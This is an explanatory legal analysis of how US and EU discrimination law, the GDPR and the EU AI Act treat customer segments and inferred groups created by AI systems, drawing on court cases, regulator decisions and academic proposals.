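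An employer that voluntarily checks the racial makeup of a discovered segment faces a legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion test for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. A company that stopped using a segment because its members were mostly Black might have to explain why *Ricci* didn't apply. Comparing several possible models before using any of them carries less of this risk.

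### Federal agencies withdraw

Disparate impact is the natural claim against the use of a discovered group, but the federal government has largely stopped pursuing such claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. The table shows the main consequences.

| Area | What federal agencies did | What people can still do |
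|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff in September 2025 to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact | Sue the employer, because the rule is in the statute |
| Housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation | Sue under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
| Lending | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its fair-lending rule, and the FTC ended enforcement | Sue for intentional discrimination, use state law, or challenge the CFPB's rule |
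| Programmes with federal money | The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations in December 2025 | Sue for intentional discrimination only |

Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported the FTC's decision in August 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group had sued over the CFPB's change on 29 October. They object to the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Theirs was the second suit against the change, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

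An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits over jobs and housing continue. But an individual can rarely examine a model the way an agency can. The Justice Department's 2022 case against Meta over housing advertisements relied partly on disparate impact, and a person who was never shown a particular advertisement would have been unlikely to bring that case alone.

### Mobley v. Workday

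Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting Mobley's right to sue, though it probably wouldn't do so now.

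In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged forty or over to join the age claim provisionally, and more than 15,000 have done so. Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs want to represent much larger classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that claims under California law also survived a challenge in June 2026.

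Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November, in which Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse the larger classes. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only when a customer switches them on and configures them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge is due to hear the matter on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

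Workday's strongest argument may concern the first of the three obstacles. To belong to the age group, a person must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. An applicant who receives a rejection email cannot know whether software ranked her, a recruiter read her application, or nobody looked at it. The claims in the case also all depend on listed traits, so if the software had sorted applicants by a pattern unrelated to age, race, sex or disability, they would not cover the people it ranked last.

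### State laws

State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. AI Law Tracker, which tracks state legislation, lists the change as in force. The ZIP code ban makes it easier to challenge a well-known proxy, but that was already the easiest kind of case. Software that grouped applicants by the shops near their homes could recover much the same information without using ZIP codes, and the claimant would then have to rely on the broader ban on discriminatory effects.

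California went further with employment regulations that took effect in October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait, and that definition could closely fit a segment discovered by an AI system. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the state replaced the law in May. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes the new law as focused mainly on notice. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* adds that a federal executive order challenging state AI laws had complicated matters for businesses.

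The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Under *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people when it uses software that materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the software played and how she can find out what kinds of data it used. She can then ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

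Under the new law, the woman refused a loan would at least learn that software had played a part. She could correct a payment that the lender had recorded wrongly, but not her label, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. The law does not cover advertising, marketing or most of a bank's uses of its customer tags. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so she could not sue under it. The law leaves existing discrimination law in place and makes clear that using software is no excuse for discrimination.

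The details were not final in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies would get the rules only shortly before they had to comply. The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which suggests that an unintended segment would not be an early priority. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the law with California privacy regulations that apply from the same day. The California rules cover fewer companies and fewer kinds of software, but they let people see a result about them and the parameters that produced it, so someone could learn which segment she was in.

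### Groups that stand for nothing on the list

All of these routes depend on a link to a protected trait, except the open-ended European texts and the notice rules. Wachter thinks most algorithmic groups will have no such link, or none that anyone can prove. She therefore asks whether the reasons for protecting the listed traits might also apply to unlisted groups, and finds that they mostly don't.

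One reason for protecting a trait is that people can't change it, as with race, or should not have to, as with religion. That reason doesn't cover shopping after nine in the evening, which is neither fixed nor a fundamental choice. Another reason is that the trait is irrelevant to the decision, as dog ownership seems to be to repaying a loan. But private companies have no general duty to be rational, and a manager who hires people by star sign does not necessarily break discrimination law. Relevance would also be a weak test of software built to find correlations, because if people who like green repay their loans more often, liking green becomes relevant to lending.

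A third reason is that a group a model has just created has no history of stigma or lasting disadvantage, and its members usually don't know one another or think of themselves as a group. Some legal scholars hold that the listed groups have little in common except a record of stigma and oppression. Others would add newer groups to the list, such as overweight people or people with tattoos, if they suffer lasting disadvantage in several parts of life.

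Much of the theory of discrimination is also hard to apply to software. It treats discrimination as wrong because the discriminator regards some people as worth less than others, and software holds no such opinion. Lawyers also need to compare groups, such as women with men, and it is not clear whom to compare with the members of one cluster out of hundreds.

### Artificial immutability

Wachter nevertheless argues that the harm is the same. Theories of discrimination law differ over whether its aim is equality, liberty or dignity, but most agree that people should be able to get an education, work, credit and housing, and to plan their lives around what these require. A teenager who wants to go to university knows that grades matter and can study for them. Wachter argues that, to allow such planning, decision criteria should be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and "empirically coherent",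 meaning that they have a proven or at least intuitive link with the decision.

Wachter gives examples of criteria that fail. Dutch insurers have charged more for flats with certain number and letter combinations in the address, such as 4A. Lenders have judged applicants by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters in forms. People can't change what they don't know about, so for them the trait might as well be fixed. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability* and traces it to five features of AI systems. The last column of the table applies these features to the kind of tags that the Japanese bank attaches to its customers.

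| Source | What it means for the person | What a readable label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She doesn't know which group she is in or what defines it | Nothing, unless someone shows her the label |
| Vagueness | She knows that something counts, such as "online behaviour", but not how | Little, because the label comes without a rule |
| Instability | The criteria change as the system learns | Nothing, and an unchanged name can hide the change |
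| Involuntariness and invisibility | The system uses things she can't control or doesn't notice, such as eye movements | Nothing |
| Lack of social concept | No ordinary word or idea corresponds to the group | It supplies a word, though perhaps not the idea |

Naming groups therefore addresses part of one of the five problems. Transparency is therefore also not enough, as Wachter stresses. A job applicant who learns that software tracks her eyes still can't decide how to move them, and a customer who learns that she is an "ongoing insurance subscriber" doesn't know which payment to stop making.

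She proposes that lawmakers and judges treat such groups as they treat immutable traits, and ask whether people have real control over the criteria. Companies would have to justify the data and the inferences before using them for important decisions, and people could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards, through what she and Brent Mittelstadt call a right to reasonable inferences. She accepts some uses of uncontrollable traits, such as airlines requiring good eyesight in pilots, and would judge other cases in context.

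Greater accuracy would address only some of an applicant's concerns. A more accurate model might rely on more stable and plausible connections, but it might just as easily find subtler ones that predict very well and that no applicant could foresee. Those would give her even less control.

### Is it discrimination?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, would reject the comparison. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) he limits discrimination, in the morally important sense, to the treatment of *socially salient* groups. A group is salient if being seen as a member affects how others treat a person in a wide range of situations. Sex and race are salient, but eye colour is not. An employer who refuses to hire green-eyed people is unfair to them, but they can find work elsewhere and their bank treats them like anyone else.

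This is a good reason not to call every odd criterion discrimination. It also explains when a discovered group would be more worrying. If a data broker sold the same segment to lenders, landlords and employers, membership would affect how people were treated almost everywhere, even though no neighbour could recognise them as members. They would face much of the disadvantage of a salient group without its solidarity. Whether they count as salient on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition depends on whether a database match is a form of perceived membership, a question he had little reason to consider.

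Others object that all selection puts people into groups. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that decisions we think of as individual also rely on generalisations. A minimum driving age treats a careful fifteen-year-old like a reckless one, and an examiner infers from a few answers how a student will do at work. Lippert-Rasmussen likewise doubts that statistical judgements violate a right to be treated as an individual, because finding out more about each person takes resources and may not produce a better decision.

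The objection is strongest against Wachter's statement that decision criteria should rest only on characteristics within a person's control. People have little control over their talent, height or good health, and employers reasonably consider some of these for some jobs. Once she allows justified exceptions, whether a criterion is acceptable depends mostly on its justification, and artificial immutability mainly shows when a company owes one. That is still useful. A bank can explain why income matters for a loan, but if its only defense of a segment is that it worked on past data, a regulator has a reason to look further. But requiring a justification for every segment would be expensive for small firms, and it would cover many decisions that do nobody lasting harm.

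### Failing everywhere at once

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral wrong by itself, since a person whom one company rejects for a silly reason can apply to another. It becomes wrong when the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same data, reject her everywhere, because shutting someone out of a whole field of opportunity requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. They propose adding some randomness so that the same people don't always lose.

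Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, worked out how to measure this, and call it *outcome homogenisation*. With *k* decision-makers, their measure for individuals is

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails the person})}$$

The numerator is the share of people whom everyone fails, and the denominator is the share expected if the failures were unrelated. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

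Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to three lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the mistakes are unrelated, 100 people get no loan at all. If all three lenders refuse the same segment, 10,000 people get none, and *H* is 100. Now suppose a better model cuts wrongful refusals to 2%. About one person would get no loan if the mistakes were unrelated, but 2,000 would if the lenders refused the same segment, and *H* would rise to 2,500. The better model hurts fewer people, but those it wrongly refuses still can't get a loan from any of the three lenders, and the lenders' improved accuracy makes them harder to notice.

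Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components has this effect. On three fairness data sets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only racial groups could miss much of it. Sharing a *foundation model*, a large general model that companies adapt to their own tasks, had mixed results. Failures overlapped more when developers trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. These were classification errors on test data, not real refusals, and the models are now old.

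Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Lenders that buy models from rival suppliers might therefore refuse largely the same applicants.

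Human prejudice is less uniform across employers than a shared hiring tool. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in whom they contacted for interview, so an applicant could often do better elsewhere. By contrast, one supplier of automated interviews had more than 700 client companies in 2021, including over 30% of the hundred largest in the United States. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer configures the tools separately. That is a serious answer to the worry that customers will reject the same people, but only if the settings differ enough to produce different results.

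Under current law, a person whom every lender refuses has no claim on that ground alone. She would have to sue each lender, and each could truthfully answer that it had refused only 2% of good applicants. To find out that the lenders had all refused the same people, a regulator would have to link refusals across lenders, and so build a database of people nobody will lend to.

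## What data-protection law and the EU AI Act do with inferred groups

Someone whose group is not a proxy for a protected trait usually has no discrimination claim, but data-protection law may still help her, because it covers almost anything a company records about an identifiable person. The main European statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Suppose a European online shop ran the system that Mitsuhashi and colleagues tried on Amazon purchases, and it labeled a customer "recently initiated new medication" after she bought one of the 84 products for her mother.

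### When the label becomes personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the shop's list of tags, the label relates to 84 products and to no particular person, so it is not personal data. It becomes personal data when the shop stores it with the customer's account, even though it is only a guess. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on the exam script of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, were Nowak's personal data, because opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person.

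Whether a label stored under a code instead of a name is personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. A label could therefore be personal data for the shop that assigned it but not for an analytics firm that receives it with scrambled account numbers.

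The GDPR also covers the clustering that produced the group, because it used customers' purchase histories. The regulation is lenient towards statistics, but its preamble says that statistical results should not support decisions about particular people. A shop could benefit from this leniency if it published the percentage of customers in each group, but not if it then wrote to everyone with the medication label.

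The customer can ask the shop what data it holds about her and have inaccurate data corrected. Correction would help her because the label is wrong, but it would not help a man who really has started treatment. Both can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, without giving a reason, and the shop must then stop. This is probably their strongest right against a marketing segment, provided they know the segment exists.

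### Whether a guess about illness is health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to *special-category data*, such as data on health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. A legitimate business interest generally isn't enough to justify processing it, so a shop would usually need the customer's explicit consent.

The Court has read this protection broadly in three rulings that bear on the medication label. *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials' declarations of private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, to appear online. The Court held that the protection applied because a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name.

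In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice considered how Facebook's owner linked people's accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. It held that if a visit can reveal a special category of information, such as health, the GDPR's extra protection for that information applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted to learn it. A shop whose system groups customers who appear to be starting medication therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that a customer was healthy or that nobody had asked for the group.

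The closest case is *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), in which a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that customers' names, delivery addresses and order details were health data even though some customers might have been buying for somebody else. If the 84 products are medicines, the woman's purchase for her mother is health data before any model processes it. If they are pill boxes and blood-pressure cuffs, the shop could argue that the purchase alone reveals nothing about health, but the label makes the health inference explicit.

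European data-protection authorities had reached a similar view in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, which give the example of inferring someone's state of health from food shopping. But the Court has not said how strongly data must suggest a sensitive fact before it counts as special-category data. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that special categories can't work as a legal boundary, because software can infer sensitive facts from almost anything. Strictly applied, the Court's approach would make most shopping records special-category data, and very few shops have explicit consent to process that. As models get better at inference, more ordinary data would fall into these categories.

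Readable names make the rules easier to enforce. An investigator who finds "recently initiated new medication" in a customer database has evidence that the shop was processing health information, but if she finds "cluster 417", she has to work out what the members have in common. A shop could tell the language model to write vaguer names, or delete the names and keep the clusters. Neither change should matter under the *Meta* ruling, because the data would be just as revealing, but either would make a violation harder to prove.

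### When acting on the label counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if a law authorises them, they are necessary for a contract with the person, or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are narrower for decisions based on special-category data, so an insurer could not normally let software raise a customer's premium because of a label about their medication unless the customer had explicitly agreed.

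Most advertising falls outside Article 22 because its effects are too small, but under the 2018 guidelines, targeting vulnerable groups can have a significant effect. For example, someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may sign up and fall deeper into debt.

Often one company scores people and another acts on the score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scored a woman whom a lender then refused. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-634/21) that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A data broker that sold the medication label to insurers could fall under the same rule. Insurers would rely more on a more accurate label, which would make it harder for the broker to argue that the insurers made the decision.

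In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. One acceptable method is to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

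The shop could easily give the customer half of such an explanation. She has the label because she bought a particular product, and she wouldn't have it otherwise. But she would also want to know why that product is in the group. It is there because a model's sentence about it lay close to its sentences about 83 others. It is unclear whether a judge would accept this as an intelligible principle.

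A company can avoid Article 22 altogether by having a person take the decision. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) advised the government on software that picks out tax returns and benefit applications. According to the Dutch cabinet's summary of the advice, risk selection based on profiling needs no special law if the consequences for a person begin only after meaningful human involvement.

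Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful". Two years later the authority checked the Dutch tax office on twelve points, and the office failed ten of them. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the office could not show that the human involvement in its algorithms' decisions was meaningful, and was doing too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to get data protection right everywhere. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights* (2026) reports that nearly two in five respondents to a survey for the Dutch authority did not know they could demand a human decision.

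### A group has no claim of its own

All of these rights belong to identifiable individuals. If the customer has the shop delete her label and her purchase history, the shop can no longer target her, but the group remains. Even if every current member demanded deletion, the shop could attach the label to the next person who bought one of the 84 products.

Some harms reach people without identifying them. A retail chain could learn from its loyalty-card data that people starting medication tend to live in certain districts, then raise pharmacy prices for everyone at its shops there. The chain would be acting on a discovered group, but its decision would use no personal data about a customer who pays cash, so that customer would have no data processing to object to.

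The GDPR lets non-profit bodies bring complaints on behalf of people who authorise them, and EU countries may allow such bodies to act without authorisation. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice let a German consumer federation sue Meta without naming any affected user, but the federation still had to argue that the processing infringed individuals' rights. Taylor and colleagues would like such bodies to be able to argue that a group's existence or name harms the group as a whole, which the federation could not do.

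The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, oversees an older data-protection treaty, Convention 108. Its modernised version includes a right for people to know the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them, even when a human made the final decision. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) explain how the convention applies to systems built on language models. They treat inference and proxies as questions of lawfulness and fairness, and warn that a risk assessment does not make processing legitimate and that an organisation may have to conclude that it should not start the processing. The guidelines are still in draft and would add no new obligations, and the rights they interpret also belong to individuals.

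### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people provide better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They describe inferences as "economy class" personal data. One of their main examples is a 2014 case in which migrants who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis in their files. The EU Court of Justice held that the facts in the analysis were their personal data but the analysis itself was not, because the right of access lets people check their data, not the reasoning applied to it. In *Nowak*, the Court defined personal data more broadly, but added that a candidate can't use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers. It is therefore uncertain whether someone can have a label corrected just because she disagrees with it.

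Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right for high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that nobody can easily verify, and that a company uses for important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to show that:

- the data are an acceptable basis for drawing the inference
- the inference is relevant to the decision, and acceptable for that purpose
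- the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference as unreasonable without having to prove it false, which is often impossible for predictions about what she will do.

An insurer using the medication label would have to explain why shopping is a fair way to judge someone's health, why recent medication should affect a premium, and how often the label is right. The shop might have to answer fewer questions, because choosing which coupon to send is a minor decision.

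One objection is that a company could carefully document a label's reliability even if the label is wrong for 55 of every 100 people. The law would need to set a minimum accuracy, and no single minimum suits both coupon offers and loan decisions.

The reliability requirement also protects people less as labels become more accurate. An insurer whose label was right 99% of the time would easily meet the requirement and would harm more people who really are ill than a less accurate one would. Those people would depend on the acceptability requirements, which are the vaguest part of the proposal. Data-protection authorities would have to decide which grounds are acceptable for insurance, lending and hiring, although legislatures often disagree about this. The proposal's defenders can reply that judges already make such assessments when they decide whether a business has justified indirect discrimination.

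Companies would also object to the cost and to revealing their methods. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling partly addresses the second objection by letting a regulator or judge inspect confidential material. It also gives people some of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, because knowing which data mattered gives them a starting point for arguing that a decision was unreasonable. But they get this explanation only after the decision, and only if the decision falls under Article 22. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would put the burden on the company earlier.

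### What regulators have acted on

The largest recent penalty for automated decisions is the Dutch data-protection authority's fine against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority found that Uber had taken fully automated decisions that cost drivers their income, and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. It has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

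The ruling should worry any company that lets software act on a discovered group without human review, if the result is as serious as losing work. But a human-rights organisation had to gather the complaints, and the drivers knew something had happened because they could no longer log in, a signal that customers who never receive an offer don't get.

During Germany's 2021 election campaign, a television programme asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded how parties targeted them on Facebook. The Vienna-based privacy campaign group noyb used the recordings to file complaints, which the Berlin data-protection authority took up. In October 2026, noyb reported that the authority had reprimanded the CDU, the SPD, the Greens and the Left for targeting people by their political interests without a legal basis such as consent. The authority did not fine the parties or ban the practice,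 and its decisions came more than three years after the complaints and after another federal election. The case against the AfD was still pending because the party had challenged the authority's investigative powers in court, so far without success.

These parties relied on interests that Facebook had inferred, which makes the decisions a useful precedent for discovered groups. The authority could rule the targeting unlawful without establishing whether the inferences were right. But the viewers had to gather the evidence themselves, because nobody else could see which groups the parties had chosen.

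Later that month the Dutch authority warned about debt collectors' use of AI after examining a sample of agencies. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for details such as bank information and social media activity. The authority sees risks of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, and says that important decisions must always involve an employee who can account for them. It announced no penalties. A debtor whom software groups with people likely to pay under pressure might receive more letters and calls than one it rates as unlikely to pay, and better predictions would widen that difference.

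The authorities decided these cases by asking whether a person had been involved, whether the organisation had a legal basis, and whether it had told people enough. None of the decisions depended on whether an inference was reasonable. The questions they asked are easier to settle, but a company could meet all three requirements and still use an intrusive label.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

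In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that can't itself identify the person, even if another company can. The 2025 ruling on coded data already leans toward this narrower definition, but the amendment would have put a version of it into the statute. A firm trading in tags attached to device codes could then have argued more confidently that the GDPR did not apply to it.

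The Council, which represents the EU's member states, rejected this change in the position it announced on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council's position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymised data. The European Data Protection Supervisor had warned that the Commission's version would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council also wants to let companies use sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, judges that the Council's position would make data easier to use in most cases, often at the expense of data protection.

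Two other parts of the Commission's proposal would affect people trying to find out about their group. One would make clear that a company may treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The other would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki summarised for netzpolitik.org in November 2026, concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

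None of this is law yet. The Council can't begin final negotiations until the European Parliament has a position, and members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided.

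### Police searches and passenger records

A separate EU directive covers police work and bans profiling that results in discrimination based on special-category data. The most important rulings on discovered groups, though, come from constitutional and human-rights challenges to particular systems.

EU law requires airlines to pass on passenger records, which authorities compare with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human-rights organisation challenged the scheme. In its 2022 judgment (C-817/19), the Court of Justice noted that individual reviews had found at least five of every six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. The Court upheld the scheme but interpreted it strictly. It ruled that the requirement for pre-determined criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the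 criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and that person would then be unable to challenge the result in court.

An authority might try to work around the ruling by having software find suspicious groups once, having officials approve them, and then freezing the criteria. The criteria would no longer change by themselves, so the ban on self-modification might not apply. But if the officials could not explain what united a group, the Court's concern about remedies would still apply. A language model's name for the group would not resolve that concern, because the name did not cause the flag.

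In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached a related conclusion about laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse large quantities of stored data by computer, in Hesse with software from Palantir. The court held that such analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because it can produce new knowledge about them. How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. The judges singled out self-learning systems, which might develop patterns independently of what any officer knew or any programmer wrote.

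The court held that when the interference is serious, the police need at least a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as life or liberty. The state laws set no adequate threshold, so the court struck down Hamburg's law and let Hesse's continue temporarily under restrictions. Its reasoning explains why the 2026 bill on the Federal Criminal Police Office ties analysis to a serious offence or to somebody likely to commit one. The judgment still allows discovery by software, and lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they restrict the types of data and the methods of analysis.

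Welfare systems face similar limits under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people for possible fraud, because outsiders could not see or check how it worked. Having an official review each flag, as Article 22 of the GDPR requires in serious cases, would not have solved this problem, because outsiders still could not have checked the system.

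### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems by their purpose, whether or not they use personal data. Parts of it mention groups explicitly. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and four of them could cover discovered groups.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What could fall outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerability | Using a person's or group's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm | Exploiting grief or a short illness; small losses |
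| Social scoring | Classifying people over time by behaviour or predicted traits, then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to their behaviour | A lender that uses payment data, within reason, to decide on loans |
| Predicting crime | Estimating a person's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits | Systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about the person; predictions about places |
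| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data to deduce an individual's race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | The same deductions from payments or text; deductions about health |

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability comes closest to addressing the targeting of people by a label such as "struggling with debt". It covers harmful effects as well as harmful intentions, so a seller could not excuse itself by saying that software had picked the audience. But a regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted people's behaviour, which may be difficult because exploitation often works by offering desperate people what they already want.

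The EU AI Act bans predicting a person's risk of committing a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force that ranked people only by their resemblance to past offenders would break the law, but one that also used a verifiable fact linking each person to a crime might not. Amnesty International's proposed ban would be broader, since it would apply even if a person made the final decision.

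All of these bans apply regardless of accuracy, so a system that guessed religion from faces without error would still be unlawful.

### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act does not ban most uses of discovered groups, but it places duties on *high-risk* systems in listed areas, including recruitment, education, public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, policing and migration. Developers must manage risks and check their data for bias, and users must have people oversee the systems. A developer can normally claim an exemption for a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption is never available for a system that profiles people.

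This rule makes profiling high-risk only for uses on the list. A shop that sends coupons to its medication segment profiles people, but retail marketing is not on the list, so the high-risk duties don't apply. Using the same segment in a health insurer's pricing model would be high-risk. The list also includes software that targets job ads, which covers the kind of delivery bias that researchers found on Facebook. A bank's marketing tags would not be high-risk unless the bank began using them to judge loan applicants.

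Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, including which groups of people it is likely to affect. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a note prepared for the European Commission's research department that suggests how to do this. An assessor rates each right separately on a four-level scale, based on how many people the system could harm, how badly, and how hard the damage would be to repair. According to the note, data-protection assessments have in practice paid little attention to other rights. The note isn't official guidance, and its method relies on the assessor knowing which groups to look for. For example, a lender could list women and migrants but would have no reason to list late-evening shoppers.

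These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved measures in June that the EU presented as simplification, and the duties for systems in the listed areas now begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender in the EU can use discovered segments without carrying out the Act's assessment, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply.

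### Rules for advertising

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. It also bars them from showing profiling-based advertisements to users they can be reasonably certain are minors. Both bans apply even if the user consents, so a platform couldn't offer the medication label to advertisers by asking users to agree. The bans cover platforms that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces, but not a shop's own emails or a bank's app.

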